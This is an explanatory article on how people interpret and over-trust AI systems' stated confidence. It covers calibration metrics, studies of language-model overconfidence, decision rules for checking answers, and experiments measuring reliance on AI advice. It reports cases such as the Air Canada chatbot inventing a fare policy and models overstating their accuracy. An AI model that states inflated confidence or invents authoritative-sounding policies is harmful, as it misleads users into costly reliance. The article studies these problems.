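# Overtrust in AI systems' expressed confidence, and how users calibrate their trust

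## What an AI system's confidence is and how it is expressed

People who ask AI systems questions can seldom check every answer, so they rely partly on how sure the system seems. The system sometimes states its confidence explicitly, with a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure", but more often it just sounds sure. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people interpret these signs and whether they give them the right weight. Their main worry is overtrust, which means believing or acting on an AI system's answer more than its accuracy warrants. Most recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text.

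Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot described a policy that the airline did not have, worded like a real one, and he relied on it when he bought tickets. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes that an invented policy has the same authority for the customer as a real one when it comes through the company's own support channel.

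### Internal, stated and inferred confidence

"Confidence" could refer to several things in that exchange, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Internal confidence is the probability a model computes for an answer. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model puts 0.60 on A, 0.12 on B and 0.04 each on C and D, these add up to 0.80, and the internal confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. Companies often withhold these probabilities, which are also hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning contains a line such as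 "the answer should be: C", the final token C becomes likely almost automatically.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase in an AI system's output that expresses confidence in its answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each question and told them that 25 means a pure guess among four options. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also offered models seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them into evenly spaced numbers.

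A model generates a confidence figure the same way it generates any other text, and this affects which figures it gives. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined. Role-play also changes the figures. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The stated confidence rose or fell to match the role, while accuracy stayed about the same.

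Inferred confidence is how sure a reader thinks the system is. Moffatt saw no percentage and had only the wording and the setting to judge from. A reader's impression can differ widely from both the stated figure and the internal one. "Expressed confidence" covers everything a reader could use to judge how sure the system is, including explicit figures and the manner of the answer.

Trust is a person's belief that the AI system's answer will be right. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, such as following it, spending money based on it, or leaving it unchecked. Moffatt's belief in the policy was trust, and buying the tickets was reliance. The two usually go together, but a nurse may believe a dosage figure and still look it up, and someone close to a deadline may paste in an answer they half doubt.

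### Calibration and expected calibration error

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Testing this requires many answers, sorted by confidence. A single answer isn't enough, because even a well-calibrated system should get one in five of its 80% confidence answers wrong.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups by confidence. In each group, take the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its direction. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

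ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |mean confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence group | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 | 7.5 |
| Middle | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Low | 20 | 55% | 13 (65%) | 10 | 2.0 |

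The ECE is 11 points, or 0.11. Mean confidence over all 100 answers is 81% and accuracy is 74%, so the model is overconfident by 7 points on average. The two figures differ because the model is underconfident in the low group. ECE counts that underconfidence as an error, but in the overall average it cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the middle and low groups gives one group of 50 answers with a mean confidence of 67%, of which 34 (68%) are right. The gap shrinks to 1 point and the ECE to 8, although the answers are the same. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

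A well-calibrated model's confidence scores can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 74% confidence to each of 100 answers and 74 are right, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help anyone find the 26 wrong answers. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

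### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models' confidence in their chosen answers averaged 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. This modest overconfidence did not hold on every task. Almost all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, while the models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was false.

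These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the team built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For the one-year margin, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. The real chance therefore rose by 82 points from the one-year to the twenty-year margin, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

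Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people. It may arise because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. On LifeEval, the stated confidence of models that reason at length before answering had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

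In at least one comparison, people estimated their own accuracy better than language models did. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. Online participants who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 70%. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so "80% sure" from these models overstates their accuracy by more than "100% sure" does.

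Xu and colleagues found much the same with school subjects. GPT-4o answered 72% of high-school physics questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21 points. On expert-level physics, it answered 43% correctly and its ECE was 43 points. When the researchers asked how many of ten questions the model could answer, without asking for the answers in the same prompt, the expert-level ECE fell to 21 points. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result for graduate economics problems. Models rated the very hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other problems were barely related to their success.

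Some newer models are better calibrated on some tests. ConfidenceBench covers fifteen models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families, using 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the newest Google models in the study, had the worst ECE of the fifteen, at 0.344. The human baseline of 0.053 comes from a single volunteer, so it is little more than an illustration.

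Opus 4.6's good result does not carry over to harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI uses each model's stated confidence to compute its calibration error on the benchmark, with a root-mean-square formula that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists an error of 46% for Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures are second-hand, and some of the error may come from mistakes in the answer key, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. Still, neither the formula nor the answer key seems likely to explain the whole difference between 7% and 46%.

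A calibration score therefore applies to a model on a particular task. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched that accuracy but stated 89.3% confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Confidence near 98% suits an easy quiz, but on harder searches through financial documents GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was about 83%, and Sánchez reports that its confidence there was the same for right and wrong answers. The paper is a small company preprint, and an audit of its grading method found that several of its conclusions were sensitive to it.

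The gap was much wider in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. These probabilities were forecasts made before the attempt, not confidence in a finished answer. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the mean forecast was 61.7%, and the model solved nine (10.3%).

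The forecasts still had some value for ranking problems (AUROC 0.714). The model solved about 5% of the problems it rated 50–59% and three of the eight it rated 80–89%. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to judge whether a proof is likely. The selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems that a model rates above 50% tends to pick out ones it has overrated. Several of the problems also shared a proof strategy, so the nine successes were not all independent.

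No calibration study of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 appears to be public yet. Calibration has improved unevenly from one release to the next, so older results are a weak guide to these models.

### Correctness or commitment

All of this assumes that stated confidence is an estimate, good or bad, of the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), of Google DeepMind, questions that assumption in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The experiment had two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and reported its confidence, with no hint that a second stage would follow. In the second, the model saw its answer again and either committed to it, in which case the answer would go to a fictitious user, or withdrew it and said "I don't know" instead.

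Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 were tested without extended reasoning, and Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 were tested with it.

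Stated confidence could predict a model's decision to withdraw an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model withdraws any answer below some confidence cut-off, confidence predicts the decision very well because it drives the decision. It predicts correctness less well, because even answers given with well-calibrated 70% confidence are wrong three times in ten. To test this explanation, Kumaran took the four models without extended reasoning and removed from their stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. If the explanation were right, only noise should remain. However, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), while its prediction of correctness was at chance (0.49).

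That is good evidence that something other than accuracy affects stated confidence. But it relies on token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, and they work poorly for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text. In four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence also carries some information, since every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. Michael and colleagues found it slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The two findings are compatible, because a score can be about right on average and still separate right from wrong answers poorly. Kumaran's experiment has not yet included any Claude model or OpenAI's GPT-5 line.

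### How training could reward an assured manner

Developers first train a "base" model to continue text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a confident answer to a hedged one of equal accuracy, the assistant will learn to sound confident without anyone intending it.

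There is evidence for parts of this account. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) before and after post-training, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On a broad test of knowledge, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but worsened the ECE of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Stated confidence also became less well calibrated. The researchers then showed the post-trained models identical answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as a user's message. The models' stated confidence was 18 points higher, on average, when the answer was presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

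People's preference for assurance may start the process, but this remains a conjecture, and Michael and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. Post-training combines several procedures, some of which involve no human comparisons, so testing a model before and after all of them cannot show which of them caused the harm. Outsiders cannot run even that test on the most widely used commercial chatbots, because the companies do not release the base models.

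## What counts as overtrust

Overtrust can arise at three points between an AI system's answer and what a person does with it. The person can misread the answer and think the system expressed more confidence than it did. They can read the expressed confidence correctly but believe it when it is too high. Or they can judge correctly how likely the answer is to be right, but still act more boldly than that likelihood justifies.

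Each error can occur without the others. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI system which expenses she can deduct from tax. A wrong answer costs her $100 in penalties. An accountant will check an answer for $15 and catch any error. The system is right 80% of the time, so an unchecked answer costs her $20 on average, and she should pay for the check. She skips the check in every row of this table.

| Error | System expresses | She takes it to express | Chance she gives the answer | Why she skips the check |
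|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "Probably", which goes with answers that are right 80% of the time | 95% | 95% | The expected penalty seems to be $5 |
| Taking the figure at face value | 90% | 90% | 90% | The expected penalty seems to be $10 |
| Acting too boldly | 80% | 80% | 80% | She knows the expected penalty is $20 but can't be bothered |

Her behaviour alone doesn't show which error she made. Clearer wording would correct the misreading, and a better-calibrated score would correct the belief. Neither would help in the last row, where she already knows that one answer in five is wrong. Errors can also cancel out. If she read "probably" as 95% but subtracted 15 points out of general caution, she would reach the right belief and pay for the check.

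Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use statistical decision theory to divide mistakes in a similar way. They separate losses caused by wrong starting beliefs, misreading a display, updating beliefs badly and choosing the wrong action. Misreading a figure and acting too boldly match the second and fourth of these. Taking a figure at face value fits less neatly, but it mostly reflects a wrong starting belief about how often the system's "90%" answers are right. Hullman and colleagues add that misunderstanding the task can cause any of these losses.

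### When to follow and when to check

Calling something an error requires a standard for what the person should have done. The usual standard is a rational user, an imaginary person who makes full use of the available information and chooses whatever gives the best result on average. The comparison can be useful even if real people don't reason this way.

A rational user choosing between the AI system's answer and their own follows whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the user on 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases and the user alone in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so the system is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%. When they disagree, the user should still follow the system, but with 73% confidence instead of 80%, because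 the disagreement is evidence against the system's answer.

People can also misjudge their own accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, point out that overconfident people may dismiss correct advice and underconfident people may accept wrong advice. Someone who would be right 85% of the time but feels only 60% sure will defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, without overestimating the system. When Ma and colleagues brought people's self-confidence closer to their accuracy, people rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice as often as before.

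The rational user checks an answer when the expected loss from leaving it alone exceeds the cost of the check:

(1 − p) × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer loses the user $100, and a check that catches every error costs $15. Checking is then worthwhile only when the answer has less than an 85% chance of being right. If the AI states 90% confidence, the expected loss without a check is $10, so the user should not check. But if the true chance is 80%, the expected loss is $20 and the user should check. Trusting the stated figure therefore costs an average of $20 a case instead of $15, which wastes $5 a case, or $500 over 100 cases.

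The system's overconfidence does harm here only if it moves the user across the break-even point. If the true figure were 87%, a user who believed the stated 90% would still be right not to check. The break-even point depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of $1,000 it rises to 98.5%, and the user should check at both 80% and 90%. With a loss of $50 it falls to 70%, and the user should not check at either figure.

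The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. A check that catches only a share of the errors prevents only that share of the expected loss, so at 80% accuracy the $15 check costs more than it saves once it misses more than a quarter of them. People may not know how good their checks are. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in their verification was 80.0%, while their accuracy was 47.8%.

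An outsider needs to know a user's costs to judge whether the user is overtrusting. An hour before a filing deadline, a check may cost far more than $15, and skipping it may be sensible. The benchmark also has to specify whose costs count, because if the penalty falls on a client, skipping the check may benefit the bookkeeper but cost the two of them more in total than checking would have.

In practice, checking is usually a matter of degree. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to search a draft for an error. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. If one draft in ten contains an error, the worker should search each draft for about 12 minutes, but a worker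 who believes that only one in a hundred does will search for less than a minute.

That worker saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but misses ten times as many errors, which adds 45 minutes of losses on average, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as they still check a little. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, because checking time rises slowly with the estimated error rate, while missed errors rise in proportion to the underestimate.

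In a preprint, Lijo, an independent researcher, tested the model's predictions on an AI reviewer rather than on people. Compared with when it had the true error rate for drafts, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of that. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### Why following a wrong answer need not be overtrust

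Even a rational user will follow some wrong answers. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. Its user would be right 70% of the time alone, can't tell which answers are wrong, and has no practical way to check them. The user's best policy is to follow every answer, which gives 90 right decisions in 100. But the user then follows all ten wrong answers too, so the overreliance rate (the share of wrong AI answers that people follow) is 100%. If the user rejected half of the answers at random and used their own judgment instead, the overreliance rate would fall to about 50%, but only 80 decisions would be right.

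*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the system whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. In the paper's example, an AI system gives the same favourable forecast for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the lender was right to rely on the forecast for the first borrower and wrong to rely on it for the second, although nobody could have told the two cases apart.

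Many researchers still use the outcome standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. They also argue that users who do well by accepting everything from a highly accurate system aren't relying on it appropriately, because they "are merely complying". That criticism is fair if something in the case would have revealed an error, such as a receipt that contradicts the system's answer. Without such a clue, rejecting the system's answers only lowers the user's accuracy.

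### Level and discrimination

How well a person uses an AI system depends partly on their general level of trust, or how readily they follow its answers overall, and partly on discrimination, or whether they trust right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose two people, Ines and Omar, each disagree with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no cases. The system is right in 60 of them, and a careful reader of the case files could tell which.

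| | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed | All AI answers followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Ines | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Omar | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80 | 80 |

Ines follows the ideal number of answers, the same number as the rational user, but she is as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one. Omar follows too many answers, yet he makes 28 more right decisions than Ines because he rejects only wrong ones. Ines would do better if she followed every answer, which would give her 60 right decisions.

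Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare each person with a rational user who must follow the same number of AI answers but picks the best ones to follow. Whatever the rational user still loses comes from the wrong level of reliance, and anything more the person loses comes from poor discrimination. A rational user who follows 60 answers gets all 100 decisions right, so Ines's shortfall of 48 comes entirely from poor discrimination. Omar's shortfall of 20 comes entirely from his level of reliance, because nobody who follows 80 answers can get more than 80 right.

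Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve decisions because they made people rely on the AI system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the system too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably overstates that loss, because it assumes the rational user knows how each observed case turned out, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

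Discrimination matters less when the system is far better than the person. In another reanalysed experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system outperformed the participants by so much that even a rational user would have gained little by overruling it.

A change in an interface can raise users' trust without improving discrimination. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. They followed 74.7% of the system's right answers, compared with 69.8% for participants who didn't see the assessments, but they also followed more of its wrong answers (64.2%, compared with 58.1%). The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers followed, a rough measure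 of discrimination, stayed at 10 to 12 points.

The display changed behaviour only when the two assessments agreed, although the system was no more accurate in those cases. Participants apparently took the agreement as a sign that the answer was right.

Two common tests of trust also give opposite results on these figures. Participants followed most of the wrong answers, so they seem to have trusted the AI too much. But they made the right decision only about 63% of the time without the extra display and 65% with it. They would have done better by following every answer, so they also seem to have trusted it too little. Both results would be expected if participants were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

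*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes the same problem as a need to both resist bad advice and accept good advice. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts on an art task, but only from 51.0% to 43.9% on a professional dermatology task. The dermatology participants kept to their own judgement more often when the advice was wrong, but they also accepted less of the correct advice. Their greater resistance may therefore reflect lower trust rather than a better ability to tell good advice from bad, though the tasks and participants differ too much for a firm comparison.

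### Automation bias and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is a tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own attention and judgement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the mental processes that may explain overreliance, along with complacency (monitoring a system less closely) and cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool).

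Automation bias describes how a person comes to rely on a system, and overtrust means that this reliance exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies. A pharmacist who stops reading prescriptions because the screen always shows a green tick has automation bias, but relying on the software may be reasonable if it misses only one error in a million prescriptions. A bookkeeper who carefully considers a system's stated 90% confidence before skipping a check is still paying attention, but she overtrusts the system if it is right only 80% of the time. Finding overtrust in an experiment therefore doesn't show that automation bias caused it.

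Algorithm appreciation is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. Choosing a route planner over a taxi driver's hunch isn't overtrust if the planner finds faster routes. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to use algorithms, often after seeing them make mistakes. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) treats both as dependent on context. Irlenbusch also argues that researchers can't tell from use alone whether people rely on a system too much or too little, and have to compare users' behaviour with evidence of how trustworthy the system is.

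### When users cannot know the system's accuracy

The bookkeeper who sees a stated confidence of 90% can't see that the AI is right only 80% of the time, so it seems unfair to call her trust a mistake. Hullman and colleagues make this objection precise by arguing that an experiment can show that people are biased only if it gives participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this requirement in at least one condition.

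They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see each flight's details, an AI system's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and "the model's confidence in its prediction". Nobody tells them how common delays are, and the wording doesn't specify what the confidence figure takes into account. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the best choice from this information, so the researchers couldn't justify saying that participants were biased towards the AI system.

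The benchmark measures average outcomes over many cases, regardless of whether the user is to blame for them. The bookkeeper loses $5 a case even if she could not have known the true accuracy. Researchers can calculate the total cost of the mismatch by working out what a rational user would do with the true accuracy. Repeating the calculation with only what the user knew shows how much of that cost was avoidable. For the bookkeeper, the total is $5 a case, all of it caused by the inaccurate score. None of it was avoidable, because given only the 90% score, skipping the check was the right choice.

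The objection still limits what a study can claim. Researchers who know only a system's true accuracy can report that people relied on it more than its accuracy justified, but they can't infer that those people reasoned badly.

Users can sometimes pay to test a system's accuracy themselves. To be 95% confident that the system beats the 85% break-even point, the bookkeeper would have to check 19 answers, at a cost of $285, and find no errors. In Lijo's example, where missed errors cost far more, a worker would need 352 drafts in a row without an error before it was safe to stop checking. Such a test makes sense for someone with thousands of similar questions, and its result applies only to that kind of question. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should inspect an AI system's work on multi-step tasks, suggests that once errors become rare, occasional checks serve mainly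 to keep users' trust calibrated.

Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot for a single question about fares, so he had no chance to learn from repeated use how accurate it was. Whether he overtrusted it depends on how often its answers about fares were right, and one false answer isn't enough to show that. The tribunal could hold the airline liable without knowing the chatbot's accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also defer to language models on life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, which have no clear standard of correctness. The checking rule can't be applied to these questions because p has no agreed meaning. Earlier research on overreliance focused mostly on fields such as medicine and programming, where someone can eventually find out whether the answer was right.

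## Measuring overtrust by whether people follow advice

In the most common test of overtrust, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them an AI system's answers, and count how many of the wrong ones they follow. This count is hard to interpret because people may reach the same wrong answer on their own, or may have good reason to rely on the system and still be wrong.

### Two-step and one-step experiments

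In a two-step experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the AI system's answer and then answer again. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from each other. In a one-step experiment, participants see the system's answer from the start, or can click to see it, and answer only once. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps and four used one, so some used both.

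The two-step design shows how people's answers change after they see the AI's advice. If someone answers "no", sees the AI's "yes" and switches to "yes", the advice probably caused the switch. A few people would change their minds on a second look anyway, and researchers can estimate how many by giving a control group a second look without advice. The drawback is that few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so can affect how far they follow its advice.

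One-step experiments are closer to ordinary use. But when a participant gives the same wrong answer as the AI, researchers can't tell whether that person would have made the same mistake without it. They can only estimate the average effect, by having another group answer without AI. If 40% of that group miss a question, and 60% of those who saw a wrong AI answer miss it, the wrong answer raised the error rate by 20 percentage points.

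### From counts to measures

Suppose a participant in a two-step experiment answers 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, and the participant's first answers are right on 60. The AI and the participant disagree on 44 questions, and the participant switches to the AI's answer on 30 of those.

| First answer | AI answer | Questions | Final answer matches the AI's | Final answer right |
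|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 86 | 78 |

Researchers calculate several measures from such counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's / all questions | 86/100 = 86% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 30/44 = 68% |
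| Overreliance rate | Wrong AI answers followed / all wrong AI answers | 14/20 = 70% |
| Underreliance rate | Right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers | 8/80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer / cases where only the AI was right at first | 24/32 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch to a wrong AI answer / cases where only the person was right at first | 6/12 = 50% |

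The last two rows form a two-part measure of appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. About half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use it. A perfect score is 100% on both parts. Unlike the overreliance rate, this measure leaves out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. In this example, the overreliance rate counts 14 wrong answers as followed, but the participant had already made eight of those mistakes alone. If the participant had never looked at the AI's answers, they would still have matched eight of its 20 wrong ones, for an overreliance rate of 40%.

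Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because papers define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis count the cases where the AI led someone to change a right first answer to a wrong one, then divide by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. By that formula, the participant's rate is 6/44, or 14%, instead of 70%.

None of these rates alone shows whether the participant trusted the AI too much. A rational user who couldn't tell which answers were wrong would score worse than the participant on overreliance (100%) and relative self-reliance (zero), but would get 80 questions right instead of 78.

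For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If someone values a used car at $10,000, sees an AI estimate of $14,000 and settles on $13,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts the fraction, which would give 1.33 here.) The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Averages can also mislead, because the mean weight is 0.5 whether half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it, or everyone moves halfway to the advice.

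The best weight to give the advice depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the AI's. If the person's typical error is $2,000 and the AI's is $1,000, the best weight is 0.8, so a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.75 trusts it slightly too little.

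### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Futurism reported that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed ChatGPT's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The figures come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint that describes three experiments. They are accurate, but they don't cover all 359 people or all of their answers. Of the 359, 121 were a comparison group with no chatbot. The other 238 could open a chat window on each question, and the percentages count only the questions where they did, which was just over half.

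The participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question invites a quick wrong answer. The best-known question in the original test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

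Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The table shows results from the first and third experiments. The accuracy columns include questions on which people didn't open the chat.

| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Right AI answers followed, if consulted | Wrong AI answers followed, if consulted |
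|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Some of the 79.8% must be coincidence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Shaw and Nave don't report how much, but their averages allow a rough estimate. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points compared with the group that had no chatbot. If the whole loss arose on the 52.8% of questions where people opened the chat, consulting it lowered their accuracy on those questions by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they got from the chatbot. By this estimate, they would have been right alone in about 27 of those cases and wrong anyway, often with the same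 answer, in the other 53.

That is still a large effect. By the same estimate, people who consulted the chatbot would have answered correctly about 47% of the time without it, so a wrong answer misled more than half of those who would otherwise have been right. The estimate assumes that having a chatbot available doesn't affect the accuracy of people who don't open it. The second experiment supports this, since participants who rarely or never opened the chat did about as well as people answering without one.

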